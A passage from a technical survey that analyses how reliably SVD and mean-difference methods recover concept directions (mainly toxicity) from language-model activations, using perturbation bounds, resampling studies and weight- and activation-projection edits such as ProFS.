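where the semicolon separates the rows. The first eigenvector was (1, 0, 0) and is now (1, 1, 0)/√2, so it has turned by 45 degrees. This is a rescaled version of an example in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, where the same turn occurs however small the change is, as long as the gap is equally small.

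The noise here has an operator norm of 0.14, and the gap between the first two eigenvalues is 0.2. The bound on the sine of the angle by which the first eigenvector moves is therefore 2 × 0.14/0.2 = 1.4, which is useless because no sine exceeds 1. For the plane of the first two eigenvectors, the relevant gap is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, and the bound is 0.045, or less than 3 degrees, although the plane has not actually moved.

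The eigenvalues are also unchanged, at 10.1, 9.9 and 1. In general, noise E can shift a singular value by at most ‖E‖, but it can rotate a singular vector much further. Two samples with nearly identical scree plots may therefore have different individual components.

This hardly matters for an edit that removes both components, since the projection depends only on the plane they span. But it matters when a researcher interprets the top tokens of one component, steers with it, or removes only one of the two. In the BERT experiments, for example, the fourth and fifth components had nearly the same singular value but opposite effects when removed. Another sample could well return a mixture of the two, and removing that mixture might not reproduce either effect.

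### The bound for ProFS

Uppaal and colleagues apply these theorems to their factor model, in which the matrix left after removal of the corpus mean is F B*ᵀ + E. The signal has k directions, so

‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ Cₖ ‖E‖ / σₖ(F B*ᵀ)

where Cₖ is a constant that depends on k. They then consider a single toxic direction and independent normal noise with a variance of 1 in every entry. The largest singular value of such noise is roughly √n + √d for n pairs and d dimensions, which gives

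‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ C(√n + √d) / (‖F‖ ‖B*‖)

They expect ‖F‖ to grow in proportion to √n and ‖B*‖ in proportion to √d. The bound is then proportional to 1/√n + 1/√d, so it falls as the number of pairs, n, or the model's width, d, increases.

The assumption about n is reasonable, because each new pair adds about as much toxicity as the others. The assumption about d is more questionable. It requires toxicity to make up the same share of each row's squared length in wider models, so if the number of dimensions doubles and the noise in each coordinate stays the same, the squared length of the toxic shift must also double. Uppaal and colleagues say this happens "generically", but they do not measure it.

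The bound also never falls below a constant times 1/√d if a researcher adds pairs without changing the model. This is because Wedin's theorem gives a single bound for both the left and the right singular vectors, as Cai and Zhang (2016) point out in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*. The right singular vectors are directions in activation space, and every pair helps to determine them. The left singular vectors list how much of each direction each pair contains. Extra pairs can do little to improve that estimate for an existing pair, because only its own row contains the information.

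Cai and Zhang therefore derive separate bounds for the left and right singular vectors. If the noise is independent and normal with variance 1, the signal is strong enough, and the matrix has many more columns than rows, the error is at most a constant times √d/σₖ for the right singular vectors and a constant times √n/σₖ for the left ones. Since σₖ grows with √n, the bound for the right singular vectors, which are the recovered directions, is proportional to √(d/n) and falls as pairs are added. This supports the part of the ProFS claim about sample size more strongly than the bound that Uppaal and colleagues use.

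### An exact result for one direction

Bounds cover the worst case, so they can be far too pessimistic for ordinary noise. An exact result exists for a single direction in isotropic noise, which means independent normal noise with the same variance in every direction. Write row i of the difference matrix as

dᵢ = fᵢb + zᵢ

where b is the true direction with length 1, fᵢ is the strength of the concept in pair i, and zᵢ is noise with variance τ² in each coordinate. Two ratios determine the result:

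g = d/n

s = (average of fᵢ²)/τ²

The first is the number of dimensions per pair. The second, the signal ratio s, is the squared signal per pair divided by the noise variance per coordinate. Because all d coordinates contain noise, the concept can account for only a small share of a row's expected squared length even when s = 10. In GPT-2 medium, where d = 1,024, that share would be 10/1,034, or about 1 per cent.

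Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived the limit that the overlap approaches when n and d are both large. In the notation used here, the overlap between the first right singular vector and b is

(1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s) if s > √g, and 0 otherwise

For 500 pairs and s = 10, g is 2.048, so the overlap is (1 − 0.020)/(1 + 0.205) = 0.81.

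The corresponding result for the mean difference is easier to derive. If the concept has the same strength in every pair, averaging the rows preserves the signal, with squared length sτ². It divides the noise variance by n, so the noise that remains has a squared length of about dτ²/n = gτ². The overlap is the signal's share of the total:

s / (s + g)

The table gives both overlaps for d = 1,024. These are calculations for assumed values of s, not measurements on GPT-2.

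| Pairs | SVD, s = 10 | Mean difference, s = 10 | SVD, s = 3 | Mean difference, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 |

Projecting out an estimated direction whose overlap with b is 0.81 leaves 19 per cent of the squared length of any component along b, while an overlap of 0.26 leaves 74 per cent.

The bound from Wedin's theorem can be loose. For s = 10, the ratio ‖E‖/σ₁ is about (1 + √g)/√10, which falls only to 0.32 even with an unlimited number of pairs. The convenient form of the theorem allows a ratio of at most 0.29, so it gives no guarantee at any sample size, although the actual overlap with 5,000 pairs is 0.98.

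### The detection threshold

The condition s > √g means SVD needs more than d/s² pairs to find the concept's direction. With 1,024 dimensions, that is 11 pairs for s = 10, 114 for s = 3 and more than 1,000 for s = 1. Below the threshold, the first singular vector is essentially a random direction, even though every pair contains the concept. The threshold is sharp only in the limit of large matrices, so in real samples the change is gradual.

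The singular values do not reveal a concept below the threshold either. Noise alone has a largest singular value of about τ(√n + √d). Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that adding a signal below the threshold leaves this value unchanged in the limit, while a signal above it raises the first singular value to

σ₁ ≈ τ√n · √((1 + s)(g + s)/s)

With 500 pairs and s = 10, the largest singular value is 3.64 in units of τ√n, well above the 2.43 for pure noise. With 50 pairs, it is 5.79, about 5 per cent above the 5.53 for pure noise, a difference that would be hard to see on a scree plot.

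If the concept has several directions of different strengths, the formula applies to each separately, with its own s. As the number of pairs falls, the weakest directions are lost first. Suppose one toxic direction has s = 10 and another has s = 3. With 500 pairs, the first two singular vectors recover them with overlaps of 0.81 and 0.46. With 50 pairs, the first overlap is 0.26 and the second singular vector contains only noise, so an edit that removes two components would remove one poor estimate and one random direction. If two directions have the same strength, the theorem gives only the overlap of each singular vector with the plane the two directions span, because the singular vectors can rotate within that plane.

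The threshold may help explain why ScreeNot, run on only 50 pairs, returned fewer components for ProFS than cross-validation chose for the larger models. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Mistral 7B, a component needs s > 9.1 to be detectable with 50 pairs, but only s > 2.9 with 500. With 50 pairs, ScreeNot would miss components with s between those values, though they would still be useful in an edit based on the full sample.

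Duan and colleagues argue that noise dominates in layers that express toxicity weakly, and the formula also quantifies this effect. Since s depends on the square of the strength, halving the strength divides s by four. With 500 pairs, a layer with s = 10 would have an overlap of 0.81. A layer with half that toxic strength would have an overlap of 0.37, and one with a quarter of it would fall below the threshold.

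The harmless top tokens at the last layer of Qwen3, such as "Conference" and "Historic", seem to share a formal register, which nuisance variation would explain better than random noise. Adding more pairs would not remove nuisance variation.

### What happens in wider models

The formula also shows how much the ProFS claim about width depends on its scaling assumption. With 500 pairs, a model with 1,024 dimensions and s = 10 has an overlap of 0.81. With the same number of pairs and 4,096 dimensions, s rises to 40 and the overlap to 0.83 if toxicity keeps its share of each row's squared length. If s stays at 10, the overlap falls to 0.50, because the signal is no stronger but there are four times as many noisy coordinates.

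Even under the favourable assumption that s is proportional to d, a wider model helps little and cannot replace more pairs. The ratio g/s then does not depend on d, so extra width can improve only the numerator of the formula, which is already close to 1 in this example.

### When SVD beats the mean difference

Uppaal and colleagues argue that DPO needs more data than ProFS because DPO averages over pairs, whereas ProFS uses SVD to extract the low-rank subspace directly. In support, they computed DPO's first gradient with 8, 32 and 128 samples and found that the toxic subspace explained more of the gradient in larger samples. This is good evidence that averaging reduces noise, but they did not test whether SVD would need fewer pairs than a plain average of the same differences.

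When toxicity is equally strong in every pair, the formulas favour the average. The SVD overlap equals

(1 − g/s²) · s/(s + g)

which is the overlap of the mean difference multiplied by a factor below 1. The loss is small for a strong signal and complete at the threshold. The mean difference has no threshold, because it uses the labels, which SVD ignores.

The mean difference loses its advantage over SVD when the strength varies enough between pairs. Both methods take a weighted sum of the rows. The mean difference weights every row equally, while the first right singular vector weights row i by the i-th entry of the first left singular vector, which estimates that pair's strength fᵢ. SVD does better if these estimates are closer to the true strengths than equal weights are.

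To make this precise, let r be the share of the average squared strength that comes from the average strength:

r = (average of fᵢ)² / (average of fᵢ²)

The overlap of the mean difference becomes rs/(rs + g), while that of SVD does not change. SVD is better when

r < (s² − g) / (s(s + 1))

For s = 10 and 500 pairs, the right-hand side is 0.89. SVD therefore does better than the mean difference once the standard deviation of the strengths exceeds about 35 per cent of their average. Real toxic texts may well vary this much. For s = 3 the right-hand side is 0.58, so when the signal is weak, the mean difference remains better at higher levels of variation.

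In practice, some pairs may contain no toxic text. If this were true of half the pairs in the s = 10 case, s would fall to 5 and r to 1/2. With 500 pairs, the overlap would be 0.65 for SVD and 0.55 for the mean difference. With 50 pairs, SVD would do worse than the mean difference (0.04 against 0.11), because s = 5 is only just above the threshold of 4.5 for SVD.

Reversed labels favour SVD over the mean difference even more. If a share q of the pairs is reversed at random, r is (1 − 2q)². For s = 10 and 500 pairs, the two methods have equal overlap when about 3 per cent of the pairs are reversed. The overlap of the mean difference falls to 0.55 at 25 per cent and to zero at 50 per cent, while that of SVD stays at 0.81.

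SVD also has an advantage when the concept has several directions, because averaging yields only one. Suppose half the pairs in the s = 10 case contain obscenities, the other half contain threats, and the two shifts are orthogonal. The mean difference then lies between the two shifts. With 500 pairs, removing the mean difference leaves about 65 per cent of the squared length of each shift, while removing the first two singular vectors leaves about 35 per cent.

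SVD is therefore useful when the data vary. When the pairs are clean and share a single direction of fairly constant strength, the mean difference needs fewer pairs than SVD.

### Noise that is not isotropic

Real activations are not isotropic, so the table is only a rough guide. In GPT-2, the direction of the corpus mean dominates the activations. ProFS removes that direction from the activation differences, but the noise in the remaining directions may still be uneven.

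Uneven noise affects the two methods differently. The overlap of the mean difference depends on the noise only through its total variance. With C for the covariance matrix of the differences, it is approximately

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + trace(C)/n)

whatever the shape of the noise, as long as little of it lies along m. SVD also depends on how that variance is distributed. Suppose the noise in the example with 500 pairs and s = 10 were confined to 100 of the 1,024 dimensions, with the same total variance and the concept in the same 100 dimensions. The overlap of the mean difference would stay at 0.83. That of SVD would fall from 0.81 to 0.66, because the noise would be about ten times as strong in each of the dimensions that matter.

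Outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of the activations whose values are far larger than the rest, are the extreme case. Such a coordinate cancels in the difference if it is constant, but if it varies within pairs, it adds a direction of high variance to D that SVD cannot distinguish from a concept. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi exclude this problem by assuming that the noise has no isolated large singular values.

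Suppose one coordinate has 20 times the noise variance of the others. Its extra variance, 19τ², has the same effect on SVD as a concept with s = 19. With 500 pairs, the first singular vector has an overlap of 0.90 with this outlier coordinate, and a concept with s = 10 comes second. More pairs would align the first singular vector even more closely with the outlier. If the outlier and the concept had about the same strength, the first singular vector would be a mixture of the two that changes from sample to sample.

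The mean difference is much less sensitive to this outlier. Its overlap falls only from 0.830 to 0.827, because one noisy coordinate adds little to the total variance of 1,024. But a coordinate with 10,000 times the variance of the others would reduce the overlap to 0.31.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before the SVD would shrink such outliers, but it would not help with high-variance directions spread over many coordinates. The resulting direction also has to be converted back to the original scale before it can be used on the model's activations.

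### Agreement between independent estimates

In practice nobody knows the true direction, so researchers cannot measure the overlap directly. They can estimate the direction from two separate samples and compare the results. Under the isotropic model, the two estimates agree with a cosine of about the overlap itself. To see why, write o for the overlap and split each estimate into a part along b and an error:

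v̂₁ = √o · b + √(1 − o) · w₁

v̂₂ = √o · b + √(1 − o) · w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are unit vectors orthogonal to b, and the signs of the estimates are such that both point the same way along b. The inner product is

v̂₁·v̂₂ = o + (1 − o)(w₁·w₂)

Estimates from independent samples have independent errors. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so these errors contribute little to the cosine between two estimates. That cosine is therefore approximately the product of each estimate's cosine with the true direction. If two equally accurate estimates have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, each has a cosine of about √0.81 = 0.90 with the true direction, and so is closer to it than to the other estimate.

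The two samples must not share any pairs, because shared pairs add the same noise to both and raise the cosine. Splitting one dataset in half avoids this, but the cosine then measures the accuracy of directions found from half the data. With 500 pairs and s = 10, the cosine between the directions from the two halves would be only about 0.68, although the direction from all 500 pairs has an overlap of 0.81.

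Low agreement is therefore strong evidence of a poor estimate, but high agreement doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept. Any error that recurs in both samples raises the agreement, including an outlier dimension, a systematic difference in topic or a trace of the program that generated the toxic texts. In the outlier example above, the first singular vectors of two separate samples of 500 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.90, higher than the 0.81 for the concept, although neither vector would have any component along the toxicity direction.

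## Measured stability under resampling

Agreement between two estimates of a direction depends heavily on how researchers choose the data for the second estimate, and drawing an independent sample from the same source is only one option.

### Resampling designs

Three common designs vary only which pairs are used to estimate the direction. A bootstrap sample consists of n pairs drawn with replacement from the original n, so some pairs appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear. A split-half test divides the pairs into two halves and compares the directions estimated from each. A convergence study estimates the direction from increasingly large subsets and compares each result with a reference direction from a large sample.

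The subsets in a convergence study often come out of the reference sample itself, which overstates the agreement. For the mean difference, the effect is easy to calculate. Let S be the squared length of the true mean difference and T the total variance of a single pair's difference. If the reference uses N pairs and the subset is m of them, the cosine between the two estimates is about

√( (S + T/N) / (S + T/m) )

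If the data contain no concept, S is zero and the formula gives a cosine of √(m/N). A subset of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of 0.55 with the reference direction from all 500 pairs, even though both directions are pure noise. The cosine must also reach 1 when the subset includes every reference pair, so a rising curve alone is not evidence of a concept.

The table compares the designs for 500 pairs and 1,024 dimensions. The last column assumes isotropic noise and a weak concept, with the signal ratio s = 3 from the previous section. The mean difference of all 500 pairs then has a cosine of 0.77 with the true direction.

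| Comparison of mean differences | No concept | Weak concept |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample and full data | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Two bootstrap samples | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 150 pairs and all 500 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 150 pairs and the other 350 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Two halves of 250 | 0 | 0.42 |

A split-half cosine of 0.4 is therefore clear evidence of a recurring direction, while a bootstrap cosine of 0.7 may not be. Shared pairs also inflate the agreement between singular vectors, but there is no equally simple formula for the amount.

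Comparing split halves understates the accuracy of the full-sample direction. If c is the cosine between the halves, the full-sample mean difference has an overlap of about 2c/(1 + c) with the true direction. This formula corrects 0.42 to 0.59, which matches the overlap calculated directly. For singular vectors, the correction works well when the signal is strong, turning 0.68 into the correct 0.81 at s = 10. Near the detection threshold its estimates are too low. At s = 3, it turns 0.23 into 0.37, when the correct value is 0.46.

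Some datasets are large enough to make the correction unnecessary. The collection behind ProFS would provide 49 separate samples, each as large as the one Uppaal and colleagues used for their edit. All sentences from one Wikipedia article should go in the same sample, because samples that share an article's subject matter are not fully independent.

The remaining designs change the random seed, the prompt template or the dataset instead of the choice of pairs. A new seed can change the toxic texts that a model generates, or the numerical result of the decomposition. Changing the template tests whether the direction depends on the wording around the texts, and changing the dataset tests whether it depends on where the texts came from. A direction can pass every split-half test and still change completely with a new template, because both halves use the same template.

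### A procedure for subspaces

For a subspace of several components, a suitable procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the pairs into disjoint samples, keeping related pairs together.
2. In each sample, repeat every step that uses data, including the estimate of the corpus mean and the choice of the number of components.
3. For every two samples, compute the principal angles between the subspaces that the selected singular vectors span.
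4. Report the distribution of the largest angle and of the average squared cosine.
5. Do the same for baseline subspaces that have nothing to do with the concept.

Both measures in the fourth step are necessary because the average squared cosine can be high even when one angle is large. If two planes have principal angles of 10 and 60 degrees, the average is 0.61, which suggests moderate agreement. But the sine of the larger angle is 0.87, so removing one plane can give a very different result from removing the other. The problem can be worse in ten dimensions, where two subspaces that share nine directions and are orthogonal in the tenth have an average of 0.90 and a largest angle of 90 degrees.

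The expected average squared cosine between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is k/d. For two-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 medium, this is 0.002, so almost any real pattern will exceed it. A fairer baseline accounts for the uneven spread of activation differences across dimensions. If they occupied only 100 dimensions, the expected value for two random two-dimensional subspaces within those dimensions would be 0.02.

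The most informative baseline would come from control pairs, such as two harmless continuations of the same prompt. If their leading directions were as stable as the toxic ones, stability would be weak evidence that a direction represents toxicity. If their subspace also had small principal angles with the supposed toxic subspace, that subspace would probably contain topic or style. Swapping the two texts in randomly chosen pairs, the usual way to remove a mean difference, wouldn't work as a control because it doesn't change the directions found by an uncentred SVD.

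### A bootstrap measure for singular subspaces

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define a resampling measure for singular vectors themselves, though for language and not for toxicity. Their method, Neural FOXP2, is meant to make Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They run sentences with the same meaning through the model in English and in the target language, and convert the activations into the features of a sparse dictionary. They keep the features that seem to control language, and apply SVD to the differences. They then bootstrap the sentence pairs, recompute the subspace, and calculate

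stability = median over all b ≠ b′ of trace(P_b P_b′)/r

Here P_b is the projection onto the subspace from bootstrap sample b, and r is the number of dimensions. The trace divided by r equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Saha and colleagues multiply this stability by the share of the squared singular values the subspace accounts for, and edit the consecutive layers where the product is highest. A similar rule could help researchers choose layers for toxicity edits, which they often do on general grounds.

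The measure has several weaknesses. It compares bootstrap samples, which share many pairs. Because it is an average, it can miss the loss of a single direction. It also excludes any instability in how the features were selected. Restricting the analysis to a few features raises the agreement expected by chance. With 30 features and three directions, for example, random subspaces would score 0.1, far more than in the full activation space.

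Saha and colleagues report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for the full method. That number is hard to interpret as agreement between subspaces, because the same column of their results table gives 0.18 for prompting the model to use a particular language, and a prompt has no singular subspace whose angles one could measure. Even if the meaning of 0.91 were clear, the result would not carry over to toxicity, since two languages differ in nearly every token, while a toxic text may differ from its non-toxic partner in a single word.

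After the ProFS edit, perplexity varied little across three random samples. This shows that the edit harms the model's predictions of ordinary text by a similar amount each time, but the directions the edit removes could still differ from sample to sample.

### Two resamples of CircuitSteer

There are more direct measurements of stability for steering vectors built in other ways. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) links sparse autoencoder features in successive layers if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It keeps the links that occur more often in target texts than in contrast texts, then averages the directions of the linked features in each layer to get that layer's steering vector. The result is therefore neither a principal component nor a mean difference of activations.

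The stability test used two samples of target and contrast texts for Gemma-2-2B, both drawn from fixed pools. Edge overlap is the number of edges found with both samples divided by the number found with at least one.

| Measure | Toxicity prompts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Overlap of features | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Cosine of steering vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |

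The vectors agree more closely across samples than the edges do. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to averaging, but averaging alone doesn't explain the sycophancy result. If each sample yielded the same number of features and their directions were all at right angles, a feature overlap of J would give a cosine of 2J/(1 + J). For sycophancy that is 0.77, well below the measured 0.969. Features that appeared in only one sample must therefore have pointed in much the same direction as those that replaced them. This is plausible, since the method selects features for their alignment with others.

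Two resamples also provide only one comparison per layer. In a separate test, Saadatinia and colleagues compared the vectors from two random resplits with those from their original data split. The average cosine was 0.827 for toxicity and 0.767 for sycophancy. The two tests have identical averages for behaviour and perplexity, which suggests that they used the same two runs. If so, the sycophancy vectors from the resamples were about 14 degrees from each other but about 40 degrees from the original. Examples shared between the resamples could account for part of this gap. Whatever the cause, the cosine of 0.969 between the resamples would be too optimistic an estimate of how closely a new sample reproduces the original vector.

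### Randomness in the decomposition

Even the same data can give different directions if the software uses randomised SVD, an approximation that saves time on large matrices. It starts with a few random vectors, multiplies them repeatedly by DᵀD, and then decomposes D only within the small space they span. Each multiplication scales the component along singular vector vᵢ by σᵢ², so the leading directions gradually dominate.

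With repeated multiplication, the first singular direction dominates quickly if its singular value is well above the rest. In the previous section's example with s = 10 and 500 pairs, the strongest noise direction grows only 4 per cent as much as the concept direction over four multiplications. With 50 pairs, the two singular values are almost equal, and the noise direction grows 69 per cent as much. The random starting vectors then still affect the answer, although using several reduces the error.

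The steering library repeng can produce different vectors from identical data. According to *Two bugs in repeng*, its PCA step lets scikit-learn choose the solver, scikit-learn selects randomised SVD for activations with more than 500 dimensions, and repeng sets no random seed. Strong concepts gave nearly the same vector each time, but for weak or abstract ones, the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. *Two bugs in repeng* proposes a one-line change to use the exact solver.

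The exact solver removes the differences between runs but not those between samples. A small gap between singular values causes both, so a researcher who fixes the seed or switches to the exact solver may miss a sign that the direction could also change with the sample. The random solver may also have contributed to the low split-half cosines of repeng's wrongly centred component. The mean difference, which was much more stable, needs no solver.

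### Changing the contrast texts and the prompt

Changing the source of the data can affect a direction much more than resampling from the same source. Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target texts for Gemma-2-2B fixed, replaced only the contrast texts, and compared each new vector with the original.

| Contrast texts | Cosine, toxicity | Reduction in toxicity | Cosine, sycophancy | Reduction in sycophancy |
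|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same domain | 0.944 | 0.191 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| WikiText | 0.646 | 0.170 | 0.333 | 0 |
| OpenWebText | 0.601 | 0.118 | 0.350 | 0 |

For sycophancy, the target texts were multiple-choice questions in which a person first expresses an opinion. Encyclopedia articles and web pages differ from these questions in both format and content, and vectors computed with them as contrast texts had no effect. Even new contrast texts from the same domain reduced the cosine to 0.446 and removed most of the effect.

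The toxicity vectors were less sensitive. The one built with WikiText reduced toxicity by almost as much as the original, even though their cosine was only 0.646, so similar effects don't prove that two directions are similar. Both vectors may share a component that reduces toxicity. For example, two vectors that each had a cosine of 0.80 with the same useful direction, and were otherwise unrelated, would have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other.

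Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern when changing prompts. The thesis examines steering vectors, computed as mean differences rather than principal components, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Seven types of prompt produced vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well on average and tended to do well on the same datasets.

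The choice of template therefore matters for monitoring and removal even when it seems not to matter for steering. Steering can succeed if the vector contains enough of the useful direction. Projecting out the vector also removes whatever else the template contributed to it, and a detector that uses the vector responds to those contributions too.

The average difference can be stable even when individual pairs agree only weakly. For example, if all difference rows have length 1 and the average cosine between two rows is 0.05, then splitting 500 pairs into two halves gives mean differences with a cosine of about 0.93. Braun reports that closer agreement between the rows predicts more reliable steering, so the cosine between rows is worth reporting along with the cosine between halves.

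### Code correctness with different fitting data

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compares centred PCA with the mean difference as ways to find a direction that distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. It tests both methods on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, under many changes of data and prompt. Each direction is used to score four candidate programs per task and succeeds if a correct one ranks first, so guessing would succeed about 25 per cent of the time. The study reports accuracy rather than cosines, so it is indirect evidence about the directions themselves.

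Each fold used a tenth of the tasks to fit the direction, another tenth to choose the layer and the rest for testing. That left about 114 tasks for fitting on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems that use external libraries, but only about 16 on the smaller HumanEval. With centred PCA in its previously published configuration, Qwen-2.5-Coder had an accuracy of 40.8 per cent on BigCodeBench, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points across folds, and 56.0 per cent on HumanEval, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Chance variation in a test set of about 130 tasks would explain only about 4 points, so most of the spread on HumanEval must come from changes in the direction or the chosen layer.

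Replacing the fitting data changed accuracy more on BigCodeBench than on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52 per cent when the fitting data came from the same benchmark, 35 per cent when it came from another benchmark, MBPP+, and 22 per cent when it consisted of programs written by a language model. The averages on HumanEval were 50, 43 and 42 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed 75 per cent of the variance in accuracy on BigCodeBench to the fitting data, compared with 18 per cent on HumanEval.

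Prompts and pooling also affected the results. On BigCodeBench, a mean difference computed at the last token from prompts that mention correctness reached 63 to 69 per cent across the models when the test prompts also mentioned it. With neutral test prompts, the same directions reached only 37 to 55 per cent. Averaging over all the tokens of the program worked best on BigCodeBench, while the last token worked best on HumanEval. The only choice that did better on both benchmarks was the mean difference, which outperformed centred PCA overall. The study centred the pair differences, so it didn't test uncentred SVD.

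### Repeatable directions and correct ones

A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues separates repeatability from correctness unusually clearly. They made a small change to a correct solution, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the changed program if it failed its tests. They used these programs, rather than independent failed attempts, as the incorrect examples, so the two programs in each pair differed only in the fault. Toxicity researchers also want pairs matched this closely.

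On BigCodeBench, the mean difference from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3 per cent accuracy. On the benchmark's own choice between four candidates, its accuracy was 19.6 per cent, which is below chance. Adding all available faulty versions of each solution raised accuracy on the pairs to 85.9 per cent, but accuracy on the four-way choice was 19.1 per cent. Centred PCA gave almost identical results. More data made the direction better at detecting artificial faults but not mistakes in independently written programs.

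Part of the failure came from the choice of layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on benchmark data instead of the artificial pairs, accuracy rose from 19.6 to 32.9 per cent. The best layer in hindsight reached 36.8 per cent, while directions fitted on the benchmark's ordinary failed attempts reached 61.6 per cent. On HumanEval the loss was small, at 47.6 against 52.8 per cent with normal layer selection, so close matching does not always reduce accuracy this much.

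The likely explanation is that a program with one altered symbol differs from a correct program in a different way than an independent failed attempt does. A toxicity dataset could have the same problem if its toxic texts were harmless sentences with an obscenity inserted. Its leading direction could be almost identical in every sample and still miss threats made in ordinary words. Resampling would not reveal this problem, or the planted topic in the skewed steering data of Xenos and colleagues, because every new sample would have the same skew.

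In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) test the repeatability and correctness of directions separately. They trained a model on molecules written as strings of tokens, then fitted linear probes to find directions for chemical properties. One of their robustness tests measures the cosine between each bootstrap direction and the direction from the full training set, after aligning the signs. They also tested whether the probe's accuracy collapses when the labels are destroyed, and whether the direction depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

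None of these tests would rule out a direction that encodes string length, which correlates at 0.976 with the number of heavy atoms in the molecule. With about 635,000 training molecules, sampling noise should be tiny, and a length direction would recur in every bootstrap sample. Elabid and colleagues therefore also removed the part of each property that string length and three similar token statistics could predict. In one of their models, a linear probe then explained 36 per cent of the variation in the number of heavy atoms, down from 96 per cent.

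They then moved along the directions and decoded the results into molecules to test whether each direction changes the intended property. In their main model, the number of heavy atoms still rose steadily, despite its correlation with length. By contrast, a linear probe still explained 60 per cent of the variation in a score for how hard a molecule is to synthesise after the correction for string statistics, but moving along the direction did not change that score consistently. The equivalent test for a toxicity direction is to intervene on it and have people read what the model writes.

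## Removing the subspace from weights or activations

Once researchers have estimated a concept subspace, they can project it out of the model's weights or out of its activations while it runs. With P for the projection onto the subspace, W for a matrix of MLP output weights and h for a hidden activation, the two edits are

W′ = (I − P)W

h′ = h − βPh

The strength β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the edit removes the whole component in the subspace, and at β = 0.5 it removes half. A developer makes the weight edit once, and it adds no computation when the model runs. The activation edit adds a step at every token, but a developer can adjust it, switch it off or apply it only to some texts.

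### When the two edits coincide

An MLP block with coefficients a adds Wa to the residual stream. After the weight edit it adds

(I − P)Wa = Wa − P(Wa)

Editing a block's output weights has the same effect as projecting the block's output using the activation edit with β = 1, apart from any fixed offset.

Projecting the residual stream removes more of the direction than editing the MLP weights, because the stream also contains the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers and the attention blocks have added. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a toxic direction when it enters a layer, attention adds 1, and the MLP block adds 2. Editing the MLP weights leaves 4 of the 6 units. Projecting the stream after this layer leaves none, but if attention in the next layer adds 1, the component becomes 1 again. Keeping the direction out of the stream altogether requires removing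 it from every matrix and offset that adds to the stream, or repeating the projection after every block.

ProFS edits only the MLP output weights in the upper layers. Lower layers can still add toxicity, and attention can still carry it over from an obscene prompt. Uppaal and colleagues list the restriction to MLP blocks as a limitation. The edit also affects later blocks indirectly, because they compute different coefficients from the changed activation.

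After the last layer, the two edits coincide again. Singh and colleagues apply the activation edit to the final activation, so the score of token j becomes

eⱼ·(h − βPh) = (eⱼ − βPeⱼ)·h

Applying the same small projection to every output embedding, instead of to the activations, would give the same scores and be just as restricted. Singh and colleagues argue that activation edits preserve a model's abilities better than arbitrary changes to its output weights because activation edits are more restricted, but that restriction comes from the small projection.

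### What an inaccurate direction costs

Let b be the true concept direction and v̂ an estimate whose overlap with it is c. With w for the direction of the error, a unit vector orthogonal to b,

v̂ = √c · b + √(1 − c) · w

If the concept contributes tb to an activation, removing v̂ turns this part into tb − t√c · v̂, whose squared length is

t²(1 − c)

A share 1 − c of the concept's squared length therefore remains. The edit also removes the same share of the squared length of any unrelated content along w. In the earlier example, c = 0.81, so both shares are 19 per cent.

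Removing v̂ can also turn unrelated content into a component along the concept direction. If the activation contains rw, the removal adds −√(c(1 − c)) · r along b, which is −0.39r for c = 0.81. When r is several times as large as t, this added component is larger in magnitude than the original toxic component. Errors in v̂ that point towards the corpus mean are therefore especially harmful, because the corpus mean dominates the activations.

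Duan and colleagues found both drawbacks when they varied the number of pairs used by GLOSS on six models. With 50 pairs, GLOSS reduced toxicity only 12 to 24 per cent as much as it did with 500, yet it raised perplexity more on every model. On Qwen3-8B, 50 pairs lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.428 and raised perplexity from 10.60 to 13.20. With 500 pairs, toxicity was 0.253 and perplexity 11.38, and 2,000 pairs gave almost the same result.

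### ProFS on GPT-2 medium

Uppaal and colleagues evaluated ProFS on the 1,199 prompts in the "challenge" part of RealToxicityPrompts, using the Detoxify classifier. ProFS with 500 pairs lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 medium from 48.00 to 26.83 per cent, while DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36.36 per cent. But ProFS reduced fluency more, raising perplexity from 29.70 to 32.50, compared with 29.86 for DPO.

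The next table gives averages over three random samples of pairs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Pairs | Toxicity, ProFS (%) | Perplexity, ProFS | Toxicity, DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.68 (4.07) | 31.19 | 47.85 (4.15) |
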